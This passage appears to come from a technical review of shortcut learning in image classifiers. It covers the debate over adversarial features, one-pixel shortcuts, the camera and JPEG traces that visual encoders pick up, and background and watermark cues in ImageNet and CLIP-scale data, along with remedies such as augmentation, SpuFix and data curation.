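In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies with the original authors' responses. One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined whether the altered images might contain faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-label images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, above the 10% expected from guessing, so visible features explain part of that result. Trained on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.8%, which gives no sign of leakage.

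*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without the alterations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues had carried out an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The first network's errors carry information about what it has learned. If it labels a horse on green grass as a frog, for example, the new network can learn that green suggests "frog".

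The objection resembles the one about label leakage in the 5% pixel subsets, but it is weaker here because the new network was tested on photographs that neither network had influenced. Distillation explains how the pattern got into the training set, but the pattern could not have helped the new network classify those photographs unless it was a real regularity of CIFAR-10.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no such regularity. The usual method alters an image to lower the attacked network's loss on the target class. Nakkiran added a condition that ten other networks, trained separately, should still give the right answer, so the search minimised

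*L*(*f*, *x*, target class) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *x*, true class),

where *f* is the attacked network and the *f*<sub>i</sub> are the other ten. Nakkiran limited the changes in two ways, by their overall length and by the largest change to any one pixel value, and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the results.

| Method | Limit on the change | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on them |
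|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Overall length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's | Overall length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Usual | Largest pixel change | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | Largest pixel change | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples almost always fool one network but almost never fool another. Networks trained on them learned the visible shapes and assigned them the wrong labels, as expected if the alterations carried no information about the class.

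Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any fragile feature in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was trained until it fitted nearly all of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This fragility is ordinary overfitting, and better training removes it.

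Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that adversarial examples can come from bugs and wrote that they had never meant to deny it. They also said they were not claiming that the dataset alone is responsible, since some architectures may be unable to learn a given fragile feature. They still held that fixing bugs will not be enough, because networks also rely on fragile features that are useful. Nakkiran's results support a further prediction, that alterations which fool many networks do so because the networks have learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues had found that the architectures that learned most from one network's adversarial examples were also fooled by them most often, and Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend.

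By the end of 2019, participants in the debate therefore agreed that both kinds exist. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that overfitting and noise cannot explain the predictive kind. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed a computer's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance, so some of these signals may be less alien to people than participants had assumed. Researchers still do not agree on a general theory of adversarial examples. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

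### A shortcut one pixel wide

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to find their signals, but Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, planted one without using a network. They wanted to stop companies from training on other people's photographs without permission. For each class, they searched for the pixel position and extreme colour that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pixels at that position in the class's images. They then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class.

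A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images scored 15.6% on normal test images, compared with 94.0% after training on the originals. Two small vision transformers fell from 87.5% and 89.0% to about 18%, and a DenseNet fell from 94.1% to 11.5%. Networks with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights all scored between 15% and 22%, with no trend by size. The pictures were still recognisable, since a network trained on the originals classified 99.5% of the altered training images correctly. A rule that works on normal images therefore still fitted the altered data, but the networks trained on that data relied on the pixel instead.

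Which remedy worked depended on the form of the cue. With the one-pixel cue, adversarial training left the ResNet-18 at 11.1% accuracy, but it restored accuracy to 83.0% when the cue was faint noise spread over the whole image. Combining augmentations that blank out part of each image or distort it at random restored accuracy to 79.7% with the one-pixel cue, but only to 36.3% with the noise. Wu and colleagues explain that adversarial training weakens global cues, while local augmentations weaken local ones.

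A pixel planted in each image to mark its class predicts that class perfectly, which natural cues rarely do. It shows that a network can classify images using a very small signal, but not whether ordinary datasets contain similar signals.

### Networks can recognise the camera

Every digital photograph carries traces of how it was taken and stored. Most are JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail. One setting, quality, controls how much detail is lost, and another, chroma subsampling, controls whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The lens, the sensor and the camera's software also leave traces. The file may list some of these settings in its Exif tags, but an image classifier receives only the pixels.

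Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether these traces survive in 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Some learned from ImageNet labels, and some, like the widely used CLIP, learned by matching photographs with captions. Others were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, mostly by matching differently altered copies of the same image.

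Ramos and colleagues reprocessed ImageNet photographs with known settings and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from each encoder's output. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression, which had six levels, and 33% of the time for sharpening and resizing.

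Testing for camera settings needed more care, because photographers choose them to suit the subject. If photographers tend to use long lenses for birds, a classifier could guess the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs with Exif tags from Flickr and masked the central 95% of each image. Every caption-trained encoder still identified the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

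They then tested whether the traces interfere with recognition by classifying each test image according to the training images with the most similar encoder outputs. In one setup, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting. In the opposite setup, only those of the wrong classes did. For the most sensitive encoders, accuracy differed considerably between the two setups. When all the training images had one setting and the test image another, accuracy was only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which changes the setting of every test image alike, would therefore have missed most of the effect.

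The type of camera used to take a photo also affected how well encoders matched images. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a recent smartphone and with an older digital camera, and asked each encoder to find the matching picture from the other type of camera. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, and in some cases accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this difference came from the heavy image alterations used in self-supervised training, but could not establish the cause.

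### Measuring the correlation

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, proposed that the sensitivity is a case of shortcut learning. If photographs of one subject tend to come from similar cameras, or from websites that compress them similarly, the traces predict the label.

To measure this, they used Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories, here the ImageNet class and the combination of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling. One counts the images in each combination of class and setting, and compares each count with the one expected if class and setting were unrelated. The statistic χ² adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. Then

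V = √(χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1))),

where *n* is the number of images and *k* is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. In the earlier calculation with cows and grass, V is 0.9.

Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. They acknowledge that these values are low and hard to interpret on their own. Chance probably contributes to them, because even unrelated categories show some association in a finite sample. For unrelated categories, the expected V² is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of images, which gives a V of about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. If the published figures are not corrected for this, about a third of V² is chance in each case, though the association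 is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

They compared published networks of four designs (ConvNeXt, FlexiViT, Swin and ViT) trained on each dataset. Those trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more about processing and camera settings, and the traces interfered more with recognition. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because ImageNet-21k also has many more images and classes, and the training recipes differed somewhat.

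### Recompressing ImageNet

For a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two modes of chroma subsampling to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to *p*. About 45 classes share each setting, so even at *p* = 100% the setting rules out most classes but cannot identify the correct one.

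They trained a ResNet50 from scratch at each of seven values of *p*. As the correlation grew, a linear classifier could read the JPEG setting from the network more easily, and the setting interfered more with recognition. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed while the correlation was weak, then fell more and more steeply as it strengthened. Accuracy on test images recompressed by the same scheme as the training images rose with the correlation. The networks that depended most on the JPEG setting would therefore have scored best on an i.i.d. test.

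When *p* was zero, the JPEG setting was almost impossible to read from the network, and harder to read than from one trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the correlations in the original dataset matter. Random recompression may also have helped by showing the network every class at many settings, which would train it to ignore the setting.

Networks trained with the JPEG correlation also became more sensitive to resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, although the experiment had tied none of these to the classes. They had apparently learned to detect low-level pixel traces in general. Tying the class to the amount of resizing produced the same pattern as tying it to JPEG settings. The effect was stronger when some classes had a fixed setting for all their images than when every class had its own setting for some of its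 images.

### Three subsets of LAION

Camera settings are harder to manipulate, because nobody can change the aperture of a photograph after taking it. Stojnić and colleagues instead selected images from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, of which about 40 million carry Exif tags. Software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics to serve as labels. Camera settings correlate with these topics in ways that are easy to understand. Photographs of football have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of weddings differ in aperture from those of eyewear.

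They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each and measured V between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light). The first subset was a random sample, with a V of 0.255. They strengthened the correlation in the second by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. In the third, they weakened it by reducing every topic within each combination to the size of the rarest, which lowered V to 0.166. These values are not comparable with those for ImageNet, which concern different settings and labels.

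Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on each subset with the method used for CLIP. The camera interfered most with recognition after training on the subset with the strongest correlation, and generally least after training on the one with the weakest. Recognition accuracy on ImageNet was best with the weakest correlation. How easily a linear classifier could read the camera settings from the network followed no clear pattern. Selecting images by camera setting also changes which pictures of each topic are in each subset, and this, rather than the cameras, may explain part of the accuracy difference. The most common topics were broadly the same in all three subsets, so a simple difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation.

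### No architecture escaped

Stojnić and colleagues repeated the JPEG experiment with two sizes of ViT and the LAION experiment with a ViT and a ConvNeXt, and got the same results as with ResNet50. They tested Swin only in the comparison of the two ImageNets, where it too was more sensitive after training on ImageNet-21k. All of these designs were affected, both those that use convolutions and those that split the image into patches.

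Ramos and colleagues found that, among networks trained on ImageNet labels, mostly those based on ConvNeXt were highly sensitive to camera traces. The clearest exceptions to this sensitivity were the self-supervised DINO encoders, which use ordinary architectures and so owe their advantage to their training. Even they are not fully invariant. Stojnić and colleagues suggest this is because two altered copies of one photograph share its camera traces, which can help the encoder match them during training.

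### Blur, colour changes and an added layer

One remedy is to alter the images during training. Stojnić and colleagues' standard recipe already included RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and removing any one distortion usually made the network more sensitive. Adding Gaussian blur made the network noticeably less sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes (colour jitter) and conversion to greyscale reduced both sensitivities. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that was among the least sensitive, uses the same combination.

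The other remedy works on a trained network. Stojnić and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and added a linear layer that transforms its output. A small classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed output. The layer then learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible, to push apart images that share a setting, and to stay close to the original output. Training alternates between the classifier and the layer for ten rounds. The training data are ImageNet images recompressed at known settings, so they need no hand labeling.

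The table shows both remedies on a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k. "Interference" is the gap in percentage points between the setup where the trace helps and the one where it misleads.

| Remedy | JPEG level guessed (chance: 17%) | Manufacturer guessed (chance: 11%) | JPEG interference | Camera interference | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
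| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The interference was modest to begin with, and each remedy removed a third or more of it while lowering accuracy by about one point. Stojnić and colleagues write that their remedies do not sacrifice performance. That claim fits this ResNet50 less well than it fits the large published encoders, whose accuracy held steady or rose slightly with the added layer.

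The layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to which camera took the photo. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on watermarks and other visible cues, where suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

The augmentations also improved accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted ImageNet images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of this gain may have little to do with cameras, because a network trained partly on greyscale images should do better on sketches, most of which have no colour. The added layer helped many of the most sensitive encoders on these tests but sometimes harmed less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

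Removing the traces is not always desirable. Networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling computer-generated images from photographs, a task where low-level traces are part of the intended difference between the classes.

### Curating what nobody can see

A curator who suspects that a network recognizes cows by the grass around them can look through the photographs and add some cows on beaches. This doesn't work for JPEG settings, because people cannot see whether an image was saved at 85 or 75. MIT's press release on overinterpretation suggested photographing objects against plain backgrounds, but that would not help either, and it could make matters worse if each class came from a separate session with its own camera. The recompression experiment suggests that regularities shared by a whole class, like these, are the most harmful kind.

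Training on synthetic images instead of photographs does not remove the sensitivity to camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings, and found them about as sensitive as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had probably learned to reproduce the traces in its own training data along with the subjects.

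A curator can still measure the correlation. Compression settings are recorded in the file, and where Exif tags survive, the curator can compute V before any training to see how closely the camera follows the label. Random recompression then breaks the link between JPEG settings and the label, while selecting images weakens the link between camera settings and the label but means discarding some images. Only about 40 million of Re-LAION-2B's roughly two billion images have the tags this selection needs. For the rest, blur and colour changes during training are more practical because they need no record of the camera.

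The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found are harder to curate because no tag or camera setting records which images contain them. The team demonstrated only one way to filter them out, using another network that had already learned through adversarial training not to rely on them.

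## Backgrounds, companion objects and watermarks in ImageNet and web-scale data

Backgrounds, watermarks and companion objects (things that often appear beside the labelled one) should be the easiest shortcuts to remove by curating the data, because people can see them. The lake behind a duck is visible in a way that a photograph's JPEG setting is not. Curators can look for misleading cues class by class, or they can train on collections so large and varied that they don't need to search.

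### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks depend on backgrounds by separating objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. They grouped 370 categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and kept only images in which annotators had drawn a box around the object. They isolated the background by covering the box with black or with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. They also traced the object's outline with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and pasted the object onto the background of another photograph.

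Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. The backgrounds are therefore statistically valid cues. The box covering the object may have helped a little, because its size roughly indicates the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

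Networks trained on whole photographs could in principle ignore this information. Xiao and colleagues tested whether they do, using networks of several designs, some trained on the nine classes and some on all of ImageNet.

| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 87–98% | 91–97% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 76–91% | 70–85% |
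| Object on a background from a random class | 54–78% | 56–78% |
| Background only | 42–46% | 12–21% |

Pasting leaves rough edges, so even an object pasted onto a background from its own class is harder to recognise than in the original image. Comparing the two rows of pasted images removes that effect. Compared with a same-class background, a random one lowered a network's accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points after training on the nine classes and by 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet.

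For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network assign the object to the background's class. This is a worst case, because an object counts even if only one of the available backgrounds misleads the network. They also estimate that a network needs the background for about 35% of the original images, which it classifies correctly but gets wrong when the object is pasted onto a random background. That estimate is probably too high, because replacing the background can mislead the network as well as remove useful information, and the pasting itself adds errors.

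Changing the data corrected most of this. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. It was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the originals when the test backgrounds were random, and 22.3 points more accurate when they always came from one particular wrong class. It was less accurate on the original photographs, as one would expect of a network that has given up an informative cue. (Networks that isolate the object before classifying it attack the same problem through their architecture.)

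Xiao and colleagues found that adding more photographs of the same kind raised accuracy but hardly changed the gap between matching and random backgrounds, even across a sixteenfold range of training set sizes. Adversarial training did not help either, and dividing the nine classes into finer ones narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Networks trained on the whole of ImageNet had smaller gaps, which they could not explain. Among those networks, the more accurate ones were better at using backgrounds but also less easily misled by them, so progress on the benchmark had not come from backgrounds alone.

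### Searching for cues without a guess

Random backgrounds deal with one known cue. A network may also use fingers to recognise a sticking plaster (ImageNet's class "band aid"), but researchers would have to notice this before replacing the fingers. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, devised a way to search for such cues without guessing them in advance. It uses a network made robust by adversarial training, because the internal units of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

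1. For each class, take the images that the robust network assigns to it, and average the response of every unit in the last internal layer. Multiply each average by the weight that connects the unit to the class, and keep the five units with the highest products.
2. Show five people the images that activate each unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted. If most of them place the pattern in the background or on a separate object, count the unit as spurious for that class.
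3. Collect the 65 training images of the class that activate the unit most, and use the unit's response to mark the region in each.
4. Add faint noise to the marked regions and measure how far the accuracy of any other network falls.

Singla and Feizi applied this to 232 classes. The participants judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, in 93 classes. They judged all five units spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". These proportions may not hold for all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi deliberately included the classes on which networks do best and worst.

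A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on the most damaging spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on the least damaging part of the object. Because this compares extremes, it does not show that the network relied mainly on the surroundings in all 34 classes. Averaged over classes, noise on the object lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on the spurious regions.

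### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

A network that loses accuracy when noise is added to the water in a duck image may still depend on the duck itself. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues they call harmful, which are enough on their own to make a network predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder makes networks predict "hummingbird".

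Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. The logit for class *k* is a weighted sum of the outputs φ<sub>j</sub>(*x*) of the last internal layer:

*f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>kj</sub> φ<sub>j</sub>(*x*) + *b*<sub>k</sub>.

Neuhaus and colleagues took the weighted outputs for all the training images of hummingbirds and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. This splits the logit into separate contributions,

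*f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = constant + α<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + α<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …,

where α<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is the amount that component *l* adds to the hummingbird score of image *x*. A component often corresponds to a recognisable subset of the photographs, such as those with a feeder in them.

To see what a component responds to, they started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase that component. They did this for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. For hummingbirds, one of these pictures showed a feeder and no bird, because a feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs and part of one in another 15%. A person then judged the ten components of each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322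 spurious components in 233 classes remained. Singla and Feizi's search of single units missed the feeder because the top five units for hummingbirds all responded to similar photographs.

To confirm the fault on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million images of OpenImages, another public collection, by the feeder component. Among the top 625 that the robust network classified as hummingbirds, they found 77 images without a hummingbird that three ordinary ImageNet networks also classified as hummingbirds. Many showed red flowers. The researchers found more pictures of feeders on Flickr, and the networks classified some as hummingbirds even when bees sat on the feeder, although ImageNet has a class for bees. The ordinary test set could not reveal this fault because in ImageNet such feeders appear only in photographs of hummingbirds.

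One could repair the fault by finding and discarding the training images with feeders, but for hundreds of cues this would take a great deal of labelling. Neuhaus and colleagues instead changed the trained network. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts whatever the spurious components add to the logit:

new *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) − Σ max(α<sub>l</sub>(*x*), 0), summed over the spurious components of class *k*.

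Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder gets a hummingbird logit of 9, of which the feeder component supplies 4, and its next-highest logit is 6. The repair lowers the hummingbird logit to 5, so the other class wins. A photograph with both a feeder and a bird also loses the 4, so the bird must now supply enough evidence for the network to classify it as a hummingbird. Transferring the repair to another network involves finding the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with the feeder component across the hummingbird photographs, and treating it the same way. The method requires no retraining or new labels.

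Spurious ImageNet is a wider test, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. A network's score is its AUC, the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a random test photograph of the class than for a random photograph of the cue alone. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1, and one that cannot distinguish the two kinds of photograph scores 0.5.

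| Network | Main training data | Mean AUC before and after SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 → 0.819 | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.910 → 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B | 0.879 → 0.884 | 87.8% → 87.9% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 0.850 → 0.859 | 81.1% → 81.1% |
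| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 → 0.925 | 86.0% → 85.9% |

SpuFix made a large difference to only two networks, both robust. One was the network in which Neuhaus and colleagues had found the components, and the other was a ResNet50 from earlier work, whose mean AUC rose from 0.651 to 0.764. Some of the first network's lost accuracy came from test images, such as those of hockey pucks, in which cropping often removes the object and leaves only the cue. For the other networks, the training data mattered far more than the repair. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, eucalyptus plants (the cue for "koala") and flags (the cue for "flagpole"), so a network trained on it has a correct label for an empty feeder. Adding labels is therefore itself a dataset fix, although "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained badly affected.

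Spurious ImageNet probably favours networks trained on other data. It includes a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet-trained networks misclassified it, so it leaves out mistakes that only networks trained on web collections make.

### The watermark on the cartons

A cue can also come from the websites that supplied the photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many ImageNet training images of the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have Chinese characters printed across the middle. The characters give the name of a carton factory or its contact person.

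None of the 50 carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use as the test set, has such a watermark. A ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all the validation images, so in this case the problem was partly visible in ordinary accuracy. The absence is odd because if even a tenth of carton images carried the watermark, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of containing none. Either the watermark is rarer than that or the training and validation sets come from slightly different sources.

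To test other networks, Li and colleagues printed a transparent Chinese watermark reading "shortcut" over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across a range of networks was 10.7 points. Confusion with cartons probably explains only part of the ResNet-50's drop. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7 points of accuracy it lost. The lettering also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is.

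The carton photographs are better evidence, because lettering that merely hid the object would have made cartons harder to recognise. Adding the watermark instead raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 40 percentage points, and the average gain across all networks was 26.7 points.

### Removing one cue can expose another

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when a network can use several shortcuts and a developer fixes only one. Each image is a composite of a car, a background and a companion object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the companion object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other.

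Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy on images in the same proportions as the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the companion object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues then tested four published methods that use labels for spurious cues, but labelled only one of the two cues. Each method reduced the accuracy drop from the labelled cue and increased the drop from the other. One method, which resamples the training images, eliminated the drop from mismatched backgrounds but increased the drop from mismatched companion objects from 11.3 to 36.4 points. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

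Some of that growth would occur even if the network gave the companion no more weight than before. Suppose that the shape of the car is right 90% of the time. When the background matches and the companion does not, the two cues cancel out (19 × 1/19), so the answer follows the shape and is right 90% of the time. Once a fix removes the background, the answer is always wrong, because even when the shape points to the correct class, the odds of that class are only 9 × 1/19, or about 1 to 2. The companion has the same weight in both cases, but before the fix the background offset its effect.

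The published accuracies suggest that this accounts for much of the result. Li and colleagues measured the loss from a mismatched companion only on images whose background matched. Averaged over matching and mismatched backgrounds, the loss is about 33 points after standard training and between 28 and 41 points after the four methods that use background labels. The loss from a mismatched background is about 37 points after standard training and between 38 and 64 points after the methods that use companion labels. The fixes therefore exposed the other shortcut every time, but made the network much more dependent on it in only one of eight cases.

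The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. An augmentation that changes the texture of the training images increased the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to carton photographs from 30 to 36 points, but with 50 photographs this is a difference of three images. An augmentation meant to reduce reliance on watermarks barely changed the background gap, which was 5.3 points instead of 5.2.

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite with camera traces: making a network less sensitive to one trace also made it less sensitive to others. They take this as a sign that networks pick up low-level traces as a broad class. If the same internal features detect all these traces, suppressing those features weakens every cue. By contrast, a cow beside a truck looks nothing like the road behind it, so a network can stop relying on one and still rely on the other.

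This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is no theory of when fixing one shortcut amplifies another.

Li and colleagues' remedy changes both the data and the network. It trains several output layers on top of shared internal layers, one on ordinary images and each of the others on images altered to disrupt one cue (the watermark, the texture or the background). A small additional classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the output layers accordingly. On a ResNet-50, this reduced the watermark's benefit to cartons from 30 to 10 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Training a single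 output layer on all the altered images reduced the watermark's benefit only to 18 points and the background gap only to 5.1. The extra structure therefore reduced reliance on both cues more than the altered images alone did, but the developer still has to know every cue in advance.

### What larger and more varied data changes

CLIP, a system from OpenAI, trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned web images so that each image's output is closest to that of its own caption. It then classifies a photograph by finding the label whose text fits it best. Its accuracy drops unusually little when the test set changes. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet networks.

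CLIP differs from earlier networks in the size and variety of its data, in its use of captions and in its loss function. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate these. They measured effective robustness, which for a network *f* is

ρ(*f*) = (accuracy on the new test set) − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

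where β gives the accuracy on the new test set that one would expect of an ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy. This prevents a network from appearing robust merely because it is more accurate overall.

Researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the images with this text as captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP, so the captions were not responsible for CLIP's robustness.

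In another experiment, Fang and colleagues used 15 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. A CLIP network trained on these photographs and their captions reached 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They then trained a network on the photographs alone and searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. About 11% of the photographs matched exactly one class, and they trained the network further on these, using the class as the label. It reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with effective robustness similar to CLIP's. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so the size of the dataset doesn't explain CLIP's robustness. Using contrastive losses on ImageNet alone also brought little or no benefit. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images explains nearly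 all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly because they let developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that more photographs of the same kind did not narrow the background gap. However, Fang and colleagues measured robustness to several changes at once, and only one of their test sets, ObjectNet, deliberately varied the backgrounds. Li and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds and on watermarks separately. The table shows their results for large vision transformers.

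| Network | Pretraining images | Background gap | Watermark's benefit to cartons | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ImageNet | 6.5 | 34 | 80% |
| MAE | ImageNet | 3.5 | 22 | 86% |
| MAE with Li and colleagues' output layers | ImageNet | 2.8 | 12 | 86% |
| SWAG, only the output layer retrained | 3.6 billion from Instagram | 7.3 | 6 | 85% |
| SWAG, all layers retrained | 3.6 billion from Instagram | 2.9 | 20 | 88% |
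| CLIP | OpenAI's 400 million | 3.7 | 12 | 77% |
| CLIP | LAION's 400 million | 4.5 | 12 | 73% |

CLIP's background gap is about half to two-thirds of the gap after standard training. But MAE, a self-supervised method that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, does equally well without web data. The two SWAG networks were pretrained on the same images, but one has a gap of 7.3 points and the other 2.9. The training method evidently matters as much as the size of the dataset, and none of these networks eliminates the gap.

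The watermark shortcut also persists at web scale, though the evidence for OpenAI's CLIP is weak. Li and colleagues found cartons with watermarks in LAION, a public dataset that others have used to train versions of CLIP. A benefit of 12 points amounts to six photographs. For the CLIP trained on LAION, the average probability of "carton" was about 14 points higher when the carton photographs had the watermark. For OpenAI's CLIP, whose training images are not public, the increase was less than 2 points.

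### Recent encoders and the limits of a list

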